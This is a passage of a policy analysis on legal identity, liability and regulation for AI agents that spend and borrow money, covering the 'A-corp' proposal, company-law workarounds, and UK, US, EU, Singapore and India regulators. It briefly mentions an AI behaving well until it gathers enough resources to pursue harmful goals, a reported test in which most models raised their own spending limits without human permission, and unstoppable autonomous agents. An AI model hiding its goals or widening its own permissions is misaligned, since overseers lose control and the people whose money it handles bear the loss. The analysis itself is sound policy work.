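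Thin identity links each action to a human principal, much as a bank's identity checks link an account to a person. This is enough when that person could have prevented the harm. Often they couldn't have, because people use agents to avoid reviewing every decision, and fining someone who could not have acted differently deters nothing. For those cases, Arbel and colleagues argue for thick identity, which identifies a lasting agent with consistent goals that the law can penalise directly. They compare this to punishing an employee who attacks a customer, which the law can do whether or not the employer was at fault.

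A penalty works only if it affects whatever is pursuing the goal. If all 17 copies work towards the same result, a court that confiscates one copy's money achieves little, because the other 16 carry on with theirs. If each copy has a separate goal, confiscating all the money penalises 16 copies that did nothing wrong. An outsider can rarely tell which is the case, because copies with different goals may behave alike.

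### How an "A-corp" would work

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and go to court. Humans would own it, and AI systems would run it.

The owners would enter their names in a register, and a later change of ownership would take effect only once they had recorded it there. They would then give a managing AI a master key that let it spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager could issue weaker credentials to other AI systems. One might allow a program to read network settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100. The register would hold the matching public keys and limits, so a seller's software could check a purchase in a fraction of a second.

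The signatures work much like those in existing agent credentials, but the legal rule attached to them is new. The law would treat everything signed with a valid key, and nothing unsigned, as the A-corp's act. The A-corp could not argue that one of its programs had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise the program as a separate agent.

Arbel and colleagues think registration will eventually have to be compulsory. Some people can't check who is behind an AI before it harms them, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others don't want to check, such as a money launderer's business partners. Under the plan, agents that deal with the public would have to act through an A-corp, and businesses would have to verify them or risk sharing the liability. A narrower version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance and health care. Sellers would normally see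 the A-corp's credentials but not its owner's name, which is hard to reconcile with a public record of owners.

### Whether scarce resources would discipline agents

Thick identity depends on an economic prediction. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and under this plan it would hold them through an A-corp. If the A-corp breaks the law, a court takes some of them, so the managing AI has a reason to give full control only to programs that share its goals.

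Suppose one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul, and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy holds the master key, it might let the second research taxis to the airport but not buy a plane ticket. If it gives the second copy full control, the two may race to spend the money until none is left. Over time, the A-corps that survive should be those whose managers shared control wisely. Each would then behave like a single agent, so outsiders wouldn't need to know the goals of every program inside it.

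This is plausible for an agent that runs a business for years on its own earnings, but it fits the design firm's agent poorly. The firm can refill the wallet whenever it runs low, so the agent can waste money without running out. Because a purchase takes minutes and a lawsuit takes months, the agent may also have finished its task long before any penalty is imposed. Arbel and colleagues concede that a human owner might withdraw all the A-corp's assets, though they suggest a sensible owner might let successful AIs spend some of them on their own goals.

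Current agents don't always guard money well. In tests by Chen and colleagues, agents often paid duplicate charges, though they had no lasting stake in the money. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models adjust their choices as legal penalties change. This is evidence that a model can respond to a penalty, but not that hundreds of programs would organise themselves into a coherent company.

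Penalties also deter an A-corp less when it has little to lose. Suppose an agent can take a gamble with an even chance of earning $4,000 or causing $20,000 of damage. On average, the gamble destroys $8,000. An A-corp with $5,000 would lose only $500 on average, because its victims can't recover more than it has. An A-corp with $1,000 would gain $1,500 on average, so it has a reason to gamble. Competition could then reward the poorly funded A-corps that gambled and got lucky.

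Thin identity needs only the register and the duty to check, so this half of the plan could work even if the economic prediction is wrong.

### The design firm's A-corp

Suppose the design firm's owner forms an A-corp for the purchasing agent and puts $5,000 in stablecoins into it. The A-corp also takes over the $2,000 credit line. As a legal person, the A-corp itself would be the lender's customer. A US bank would have to identify an individual who runs the A-corp, but there may be none. The owner would have to accept that role, or regulators would have to change the rule.

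The A-corp would owe the $2,000, whereas today the design firm would. If the agent draws the full amount, spends all but $400 and then stops paying, the lender recovers $400 and loses $1,600. It can't collect from the firm's bank account, and font licences are probably worth little to it.

A lender would charge more interest to account for this. With the funding cost and default risk used earlier, the break-even interest rate rises from 2.1% to 5.3% if the share the lender expects to recover falls from 80% to 20%. The lender might instead ask the owner for a personal guarantee, which would cancel most of the protection she wanted from the A-corp.

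The A-corp would resolve one of the earlier loan disputes, in which an agent with permission only to make purchases borrowed $2,000 from an unknown lender. If the agent's credential didn't permit borrowing, the register would show that, and the lender would have no contract to enforce. But taken literally, the same rule would bind the A-corp to a loan that a thief signed with a copied master key, whereas today the firm would have a reasonable defence.

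### Limited liability and hidden owners

Arbel and colleagues would let owners keep limited liability, which normally limits their losses to what they invested. They argue that owners can't prevent many of the harms their agents cause, and that the protection would encourage people to register. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on legal personality for AI, objects that company law already struggles with owners who take risks at other people's expense, and that similar protection for AI would make this worse. It adds that software can already trade and negotiate contracts for humans, so commerce doesn't need a new legal person.

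Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would list each AI system as a legal object, without creating a legal entity. Each system would be attached to one or more identified people or companies, who could revoke its authority. This would provide thin identity, but the people or companies behind the design firm's agent would still owe its debts.

Arbel and colleagues answer the objection about limited liability by pointing to existing legal doctrines. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay personally if they use a company for fraud, mix its money with their own or leave it with too little capital. Owners are also liable for harm they order or negligently cause. If these rules prove too weak, legislators could expand them or remove limited liability.

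*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, suggests that the current rules may be too weak. A New York taxi injured a pedestrian, who sued the man behind the taxi company. The pedestrian alleged that the man had divided his fleet among ten companies, most with two taxis each and only the minimum $10,000 of insurance per taxi. The state's highest court held that thin funding alone was not enough to make him pay personally. An owner of AI agents could copy this structure by creating a separate A-corp for every task. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, but that would work only if the costs were high enough.

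A swindler could also pay someone with no assets to register as the owner, and the register would then lead investigators to the wrong person. Compulsory registration wouldn't prevent this, but it would stop people from avoiding the register by using an ordinary company. That is an easy way to stay hidden in the United States, because in March 2025 FinCEN exempted US-formed companies from reporting their beneficial owners to it.

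Other critics worry that an AI might behave well until it controls enough resources to pursue harmful goals, and that A-corps would help it accumulate those resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, whereas a harmful AI without an A-corp would gather resources in secret. They also expect other A-corps to resist an AI that threatened the legal order they profit from. This last argument is weaker if many A-corps run on the same model and fail in the same way.

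Even law-abiding A-corps could come to own much of the economy. One reply is that without A-corps, the profits of automation might go to a few AI companies instead, and that governments can tax A-corps and voters can ban them from critical sectors. This assumes that A-corps' owners don't gain enough influence to block such laws. Because humans would own the A-corps, profits could also become concentrated among people who can afford many of them.

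### Minimum capital, insurance and guarantees

Legislators could require an A-corp to have more money behind it. The table compares three ways to do this, for a lender owed $2,000 and a stranger who suffers $50,000 of damage caused by the agent. It treats each claim separately and assumes the A-corp's wallet is empty.

| Safeguard | Lender owed $2,000 | Stranger owed $50,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
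| $10,000 in a locked account | Recovers everything | Recovers $10,000 | Owners of 100 A-corps must set aside $1 million |
| $100,000 of liability insurance | Recovers nothing | Recovers everything, if the policy covers the act | Insurers may exclude the most serious risks |
| Owner's guarantee to the lender | Recovers everything, if the owner can pay | Recovers nothing | Only creditors who negotiate with the owner benefit |

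The account has to be locked because ordinary minimum-capital rules don't stop a company from spending its capital. A German GmbH needs €25,000 to start, but it can use that money in its business and lose it. A private UK company can start with a single £1 share. A fixed minimum is also a poor match for risk, since an agent that buys fonts needs less capital than one that drives a lorry.

Insurance is most useful for protecting strangers, who can't negotiate with the agent's owner before an accident. Insurers also have a reason to inspect agents and charge more for dangerous ones. But insurance often excludes deliberate harm, and it isn't clear how that exclusion would apply when an agent chose a harmful action that no human intended.

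In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots and a status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous ones. The Commission never proposed such a status. Blycha and colleagues warn that if legislators make the people who deploy agents strictly liable (liable even without fault), they also need to make that liability insurable, or people will stop using agents.

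For the design firm's A-corp, a guarantee of the $2,000 credit line and a modest insurance policy would cover the most likely losses. The guarantee would also make it harder to use a nominee, since a lender would not accept a guarantee from somebody with no money.

### What company law already allows

Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, and a UK company needs at least one human director. A US limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, because its members can largely set their own management rules in an operating agreement.

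Shawn Bayern, a US law professor, has argued since 2014 that software could control a company by using the flexibility of LLC law. A person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. The person then withdraws, leaving the LLC as a legal person that has no members and is controlled by the program.

The withdrawal is the most doubtful step. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, but other scholars dispute that legislators meant to allow companies without members. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) cautiously agrees with Bayern, finding that an AI can't establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee it but might in theory create an LLC without members. It also suggests that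 strict liability could make an AI's creator pay for harm the creator couldn't have foreseen.

The design firm could form an ordinary LLC, remain its only member instead of withdrawing, and let the agent make purchases within agreed limits. For a filing fee of at most a few hundred dollars, the firm would get much of the asset protection of an A-corp. But no public register would list the agent's keys and limits, and sellers would have no duty to check them. Lynn LoPucki, another US law professor, would rather ban companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

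Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern them partly through programs on a blockchain. Wyoming's 2021 law allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed". Arbel and colleagues see these laws as a precedent for replacing human managers with software. But they would not build A-corps on a blockchain. Blockchain systems typically let people act anonymously and without government involvement, and A-corps are meant to do the opposite.

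A bill in Argentina would go further. President Javier Milei submitted it in May, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that AI agents or robots could run a company that holds assets and signs contracts, even if it had no human shareholders. The most autonomous version would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter, who would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If the promoter's liability covers only those obligations, a lender that made a $2,000 loan one year later might have no human to pursue.

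The bill's future is uncertain. A Senate committee resumed debate on it in August, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. Later that month the government decided to revise it after criticism, mainly the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, by contrast, passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and to stop people from using it to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

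A simple ban on AI personhood probably wouldn't stop software from running a company, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would ban AI personhood and also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. The ban on AI managers would prevent an A-corp from operating as planned, and could affect an ordinary LLC if its agreement put an AI in charge.

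The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, took a more open position in a 2025 discussion paper. It raised legal personality for AI as one possible response when an autonomous system causes harm and no person is liable, but noted that developers might use that status to avoid responsibility. It suggested that current systems were not advanced enough to justify the change, and it made no formal recommendation.

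### Agents with no human sponsor

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes agents that would not depend on any human. An agent would create its own identity, keep its own crypto wallet and sell services to pay for computing power and electricity, which it would buy through decentralised networks. An agent without collateral could borrow against its reputation, a score based on its past work, and a default would lower the score.

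Xu reasons that an agent can't be meaningfully shamed, imprisoned or fined, so programs on a blockchain must enforce its agreements. This works when one agent hires another for a calculation that a program can check, because the program can hold the payment until the result arrives. An unsecured loan is harder to enforce because the lender gives up the money first and would have nobody to sue if an agent without a sponsor defaulted.

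Xu proposes permanent records of misconduct, but an agent could escape them by taking a new identity, as it could with existing lenders' credit records. The paper also describes machines as having no drive of their own to survive or prosper, so it is less clear why a lower score would stop an agent from defaulting.

Xu's plan would also weaken the pressure to register that Arbel and colleagues rely on. They want sellers of computing power to deal only with registered A-corps, so that an unregistered AI struggles to run. An agent that could earn crypto and buy computing power from anonymous suppliers could run without registering. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto. A lender can protect itself by refusing to lend to such an agent, but a stranger harmed by the agent would have no owner or insurer to claim from, and perhaps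 no way to make it stop.

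## What regulators have proposed

Only a legislature could create something like an A-corp. Financial regulators have mostly worked on the narrower problem of how a bank or lender can deal safely with an agent while the person behind it stays responsible. A regulator's rules bind the firms they cover. Its guidance explains how it reads existing rules, so a firm that ignores the guidance may be breaking one of them. A proposal has no effect until it is adopted. Most official statements about agents and money are guidance or proposals, and the UK has produced some of the most detailed.

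### The Mills Review

The board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills made seven recommendations in July 2026, drawing on 140 written submissions. They are not binding, because the FCA's board and executives decide whether to adopt them.

Mills considers the existing framework sound. Respondents mostly wanted to know how it applies to AI, and no firm asked for changes to the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm's business. The framework's other main element is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

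But an agent that acts by itself also needs infrastructure that the UK lacks. Mills divides this into six building blocks:

- **Data.** The agent needs to know its customer's goal, the products and prices on offer, and the results of its own actions.
- **Identity.** A firm needs to verify both the human and the agent. The UK has no registry of agent operators and does not require firms to verify agents.
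- **Authorisation and delegation.** A customer needs a way to give limited consent that she can withdraw, and a firm needs to check it in real time.
- **Payments.** The current rulebook assumes that a human approves each payment.
- **Liability.** Firms and customers need to know who pays when an agent causes a loss.
- **Supervision and audit.** Regulators and customers need a record of what an agent did and on whose authority.

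Liability affects the other five. If a bank can't tell who would pay for a mistake by another company's agent, Mills expects it to ask the customer to confirm every step. A student who has already authorised the purchase of a £400 laptop would still have to approve the payment. Better identity checks alone would not change the bank's incentive to ask for these confirmations.

The fifth recommendation is that the FCA consider leading a framework for agents in financial services. The framework would set minimum conditions for an agent that acts for a consumer, including valid instructions, a link to a verified identity, and a mandate with a scope, limits and a way to revoke it. Firms would also have to show how they control agents and step in when something goes wrong. Mills wants a set of principles built on existing rules, not a new regime.

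He describes four routes to a common standard.

| Route | Who would develop it | Whom it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted agent protocol | The FCA | Firms that build agents for financial services |
| Standards within Open Finance | An industry committee, with regulators' input | Agents that use customers' shared financial data |
| An international protocol | The FCA and foreign standard-setters | Firms that work in several countries |
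| A protocol for the whole economy | Several UK regulators, perhaps with the government | Shops and other businesses as well as financial firms |

Mills prefers the Open Finance route, which would extend existing data sharing for bank accounts to savings, investments, insurance and loans. A standard developed there could therefore cover more than payments, but people may use agents widely before it is ready. He also thinks an FCA protocol could work, either before the Open Finance route or alongside it.

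It seems better to start with a short FCA protocol, because agents can already pay and borrow. The protocol could define a mandate and a revocation message, and leave the format of insurance or pension data until later. Only the economy-wide route would clearly cover the font seller, which is not a financial firm, but Mills recognises that this route might exceed the FCA's powers or capacity.

Another recommendation is to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a financial licence and those that don't. About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. A further recommendation is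 for the FCA to use AI itself to spot patterns across firms, such as one model update that harms customers of several lenders. Human supervisors would still make the key decisions.

### What the FCA told firms in November

In general, the FCA does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI. But in March, in its payments priorities for 2026, it said it would consider whether agentic payments need new or changed regulation. Payment Expert (2026) described this as a notable step beyond applying existing frameworks.

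The FCA guidance of 24 November applies existing rules. According to Albu, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it. They should understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and how to control them in real time and under stress.

Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank needs to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

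This leaves the decision with each bank. One could refuse all outside agents, another could accept those with a signed mandate, and both could say they had followed the guidance. The law firm Freshfields (2026) had asked in May whether the Consumer Duty effectively requires institutions to accommodate autonomous payments when customers want them, and a request to consider the matter doesn't answer that question. A bank that refuses agents avoids some fraud but may stop a customer from moving her savings to a better rate, so the Duty could support either refusing or accepting agents.

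The guidance is firmer with technology companies and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that they could come under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments easier or take investment decisions. Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for a licence. Albu lists payment services, credit broking, financial promotions and financial advice among the activities that may require one. A product can also become subject to regulation later, for example when an assistant that compared laptops begins to fill in loan applications.

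The guidance creates no new penalty, but carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation is already a crime. If an unlicensed broker brings a borrower to a licensed lender, the lender generally can't enforce the loan unless the FCA or a court allows it. A lender that accepts applications from agents therefore has good reason to check which company sent each one.

The FCA plans regular updates and an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), updated on 1 December, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), the examples include the point that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. None of this specifies what the limits should be or who must enforce them.

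### Other UK regulators and the Treasury

If the student's shopping agent reads her bank data, ranks lenders by commission and sends her to one of them, it may raise data protection, consumer law and credit broking issues for several regulators at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises a March 2026 paper in which UK regulators looked at such overlaps and the gaps that sector-based rules leave.

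The FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what work each regulator has under way. In a letter of 16 November (DRCF, 2026), they told the Chancellor and three other ministers about that work and what they expect of firms that launch such agents.

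The statement and the letter coordinate regulators who already have powers. They could keep an AI company from getting four conflicting answers, but they don't give the student a new right to a refund.

Changing the law is up to Parliament and, for payments, the Treasury. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Treasury wants work on agentic payments to focus on accountability for agents' transactions, ways to identify and verify agents, and technical standards that let machines authenticate each other. The Treasury wants industry to lead on standards but is open to legislating.

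The Treasury also ran a consultation on payment law from 14 July to 6 October 2026. Buckingham Capital Consulting, a compliance consultancy, explains that the Treasury asked about authentication and liability for agents' payments. The Treasury also proposed to move detailed requirements from legislation into FCA rules, and to extend the framework to UK-issued stablecoins used for payments. The move to FCA rules could matter most for agents, because the FCA could then adapt a technical requirement without new legislation. Including stablecoins could eventually give some protection to people whose stablecoins a provider holds.

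### US hearings and statements

The US debate has produced less guidance. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September, Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, said agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers pressed Circle on settlement through smart contracts and on identity controls for transactions initiated by software.

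Circle sells the kind of system that Tarbert described, but speed is easier to provide than control over an agent's spending. Charles (2026) writes in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on Circle wallets without human permission, but gives no details of the test. If an agent can change its own limit, the limit protects nobody, even if the payment system reliably identifies the owner.

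Congress has also considered a broader bill on AI in finance, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, introduced in 2025. It would require federal regulators to set up programmes in which supervised firms could test AI projects under modified rules. A bank could use such a programme to test its own agent, but the bill was not designed to set duties for an agent that a customer brings to the bank.

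Two governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have spoken about the risks. Christopher Waller, who oversees the Fed's payment operations, said in September that AI could make payments more efficient and secure but also create new dangers (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments*).

Michael Barr went further on 16 November, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026). Charles quotes him as saying that major banks have found agents trying to act in retail accounts and could not verify who the agents were, whether customers had consented, or whether the actions matched their instructions. Barr called for strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do, and "explicit consent verification for specific actions". He also warned that agents could move deposits fast enough for a bank run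 to happen in minutes.

Barr's consent test may be stricter than Mills's, which would let a firm check authority without going back to the customer at each step. If "specific actions" in Barr's test means individual payments, the design firm would have to approve every database query its agent buys. But if it means a defined type of payment, such as fonts up to $500, a mandate could satisfy both tests. A rule would have to define the phrase more precisely than a speech does.

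*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and customers' reluctance to move their money as reasons such runs are unlikely. Both barriers could weaken. Customers stay put partly because switching banks is tedious, and an agent can do it for them.

Around the same time, Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, raised concerns about market risks from AI, dependence on a few technology providers and cyber threats, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) covered comments made on 16 November by financial officials on opposite sides of the world and identified two concerns they shared. The first was keeping institutions accountable for the agents they deploy, and the second was establishing whether a customer's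 agent has authority to move money. Barr's remarks about retail accounts concern the second.

These were speeches, and the agencies have mostly avoided the subject in their formal documents. The bank supervisors' model-risk guidance excludes agentic AI, and FinCEN's 2026 proposals on identity checks do not give software a separate identity.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) dropped its plan for stablecoin refunds. But in August 2025 it reopened its rule on customers' access to their own financial data and asked who may request data as a consumer's "representative". Its answer could decide whether banks must give an agent's supplier a secure connection or may refuse. Without that connection, some customers will keep sharing their passwords.

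### Whether US regulators have authority over agents

The argument that US regulators lack authority starts with which companies they can examine. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators examine banks and, under the Bank Service Company Act, companies that perform certain services for banks. An AI company whose assistant logs in to a bank account for a customer works for the customer, not the bank. Examiners can ask Bank of America how it controls such logins, but they can't inspect the AI company on that basis.

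The CFPB can supervise some companies that aren't banks. In November 2024 it adopted a rule that let it examine the largest digital payment apps. The rule might have covered a large supplier of payment agents, but Congress overturned it in May 2025. The agency can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law permits it.

The argument is weaker for punishing misconduct. Federal consumer finance law covers companies that process payments for consumers by technological means, with some exceptions, and bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. If a supplier promised a $400 limit that didn't work, the CFPB could probably bring a case without having examined the company first. It can also supervise an individual company if it has reasonable cause to believe the company's conduct poses risks to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also act against deceptive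 claims.

The clearest gap is in routine inspection before anything goes wrong. An enforcement case may take years and depends on somebody noticing a pattern in many small losses. The gap is wider for business customers such as the design firm, because the CFPB's powers mainly protect consumers.

Congress could let bank regulators or the CFPB examine suppliers whose agents move more than a set amount of customers' money. Until it does, regulators can act only through the banks. This encourages banks to block agents, because a bank answers to its examiner for any login it allows but has no say in how the agent works.

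### Singapore, the European Union and India

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and tell users what they are responsible for. It also advises them to consider requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, including payments.

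The framework is voluntary and covers every industry, so it doesn't specify who refunds a mistaken payment. In November 2025 the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions that would cover AI agents. Guidelines in Singapore are not binding law, but the authority can take a firm's compliance into account when it assesses the firm's risk. The authority also convenes BuildFin.ai, the platform for the card networks' joint work on recognising agents.

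The EU relies on broad laws that bind directly. Mills writes that it is addressing agent authorisation through the AI Act and PSD3, a package of new payment laws. The AI Act only partly covers borrowing. It treats software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, which puts duties on the software's developer and on the lender that uses it to score the student. An agent that fills in her application does not assess her credit, so it probably falls outside that category. The payment package deals with consent and refunds, but EU law has no standard mandate that a customer could give one agent for payments, savings and loans.

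India's example shows that a shared payment system can support purchases by AI agents, and limit them, before there is a law on agents. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between accounts at different banks, and Mills reports that it is integrating with AI assistants at scale. In October 2025, the organisation that runs UPI began a pilot of purchases through ChatGPT with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay. The pilot used a feature that lets a customer have their bank set aside a sum for a particular merchant, and the agent can spend only from that sum.

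Almost every Indian adult also has a number in Aadhaar, the national identity system, which makes it easier to verify the person behind an agent but does not identify the agent itself. Mills therefore wants the UK to link any agent ID to a human's digital identity, but does not propose a particular system for identifying the humans.

Adoption in Asia may already be much larger than the blockchain figures suggest. Mills notes that Alipay's payment system for agents processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026, about 35 times the weekly average that Ling and colleagues found on Base. People may have approved many of the Alipay purchases, so the figure doesn't show how often agents spent money without supervision. But with use this high, a standard due in several years could arrive after people have settled on a private one.

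### Applying existing law or writing rules for agents

Most of these regulators start from existing law, which attaches duties to an activity. A company that arranges loans for others needs a broker's licence whether it employs people or runs software, and a lender owes a borrower the same information however the application arrives. Companies therefore have little room to avoid a rule by changing their technology. Legislators also don't have to describe products that may change within a year, which is the FCA's main reason for avoiding detailed rules.

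The approach works less well where a rule depends on something a human used to do. UK open banking requires a customer to click "approve", and Mills points out that this can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks. Under Regulation E, the treatment of a payment depends on whether a "person" initiated it. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the core problem is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, for example because the model made something up. Requiring the supplier to hold a licence doesn't settle whether the payer authorised a payment.

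While liability is unclear, delay also lets banks write terms that put the loss on customers, and lets card networks and technology companies set their own identity standards. Mills warns that these private standards tend to favour established companies, because a small firm has to comply with several at once.

The US E-SIGN Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. One objection to rules for agents is that a broad definition of an AI agent would cover an ordinary standing order, while a narrow one would soon be out of date. The Act largely avoids this problem because its test would still work if the technology changed completely.

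A stronger objection is that legislators could write the wrong technical design into law. AP2's structure has already changed between versions, and a law that copied an early version could have preserved its faults. Legislators can reduce this risk by specifying the required result and leaving the message format to a standards body.

Two narrow rules would fill most of the gap in payment rules. The first would require a bank that accepts a customer's mandate to enforce its limits and to stop payments once the customer revokes it. The second would make the agent's supplier bear the loss when the agent misreads an instruction and pays more than the customer allowed. In the laptop case, a bank that had accepted the £400 mandate would have to refuse the £1,400 payment. If the bank never received a mandate, the agent's supplier would owe the student the extra £1,000, less whatever she got back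 by returning the laptop.

Neither rule would require a new licence or legal status for agents. The second rule would raise suppliers' costs, and some suppliers might charge more or refuse large purchases. That seems acceptable, because the supplier is best placed to enforce the limit.

Borrowing needs less new law, because regulators could confirm that an agent may draw on a credit line its principal has signed for, and that the principal must sign again before the agent borrows from a new lender. The FCA could do this through guidance, although only Parliament could change the UK's signature requirement for consumer loans.

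### How the positions compare

In the table, "binding" means general law that applies whether or not an agent is involved, unless the entry mentions software. "Guidance" and "proposal" mean documents that deal with AI agents.

| Issue | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Binding: identify the customer. Guidance: work out how to recognise an agent. Proposal: an agent ID | Binding: identify the customer. No federal agent ID rule | Binding: identify the customer, with a single EU rulebook from July 2027 | Binding: identify the customer. Guidance: control and trace agents |
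| Authority | Binding: the payer must consent. Guidance: check what the agent may do. Proposal: standard mandates | Binding: payment law asks whether the user had authority. Barr's call for explicit consent is only a speech | Binding: the payer must consent | Guidance: limit the agent's powers and consider human approval for payments |
| Liability | Binding: refund rules. Guidance: regulated firms answer for their own AI. Proposal: the Treasury's consultation | Binding: refund rules, which don't settle agents' mistakes | Binding: refund rules, with a replacement provisionally agreed | Guidance: keep humans accountable |
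| AML | Binding: monitor and report | Binding: monitor and report. Supervisors' model-risk guidance excludes agentic AI | Binding: monitor and report | Binding: monitor and report. Proposal: AI risk guidelines for financial firms |
| Borrowing | Binding: lending and broking rules. Guidance: a supplier whose agent arranges loans may need a licence | Binding: lending rules, and E-SIGN's recognition of contracts made by "electronic agents" | Binding: consumer credit rules, and AI Act duties for credit scoring | Binding: lending rules, and a statute that recognises contracts made by automated systems |
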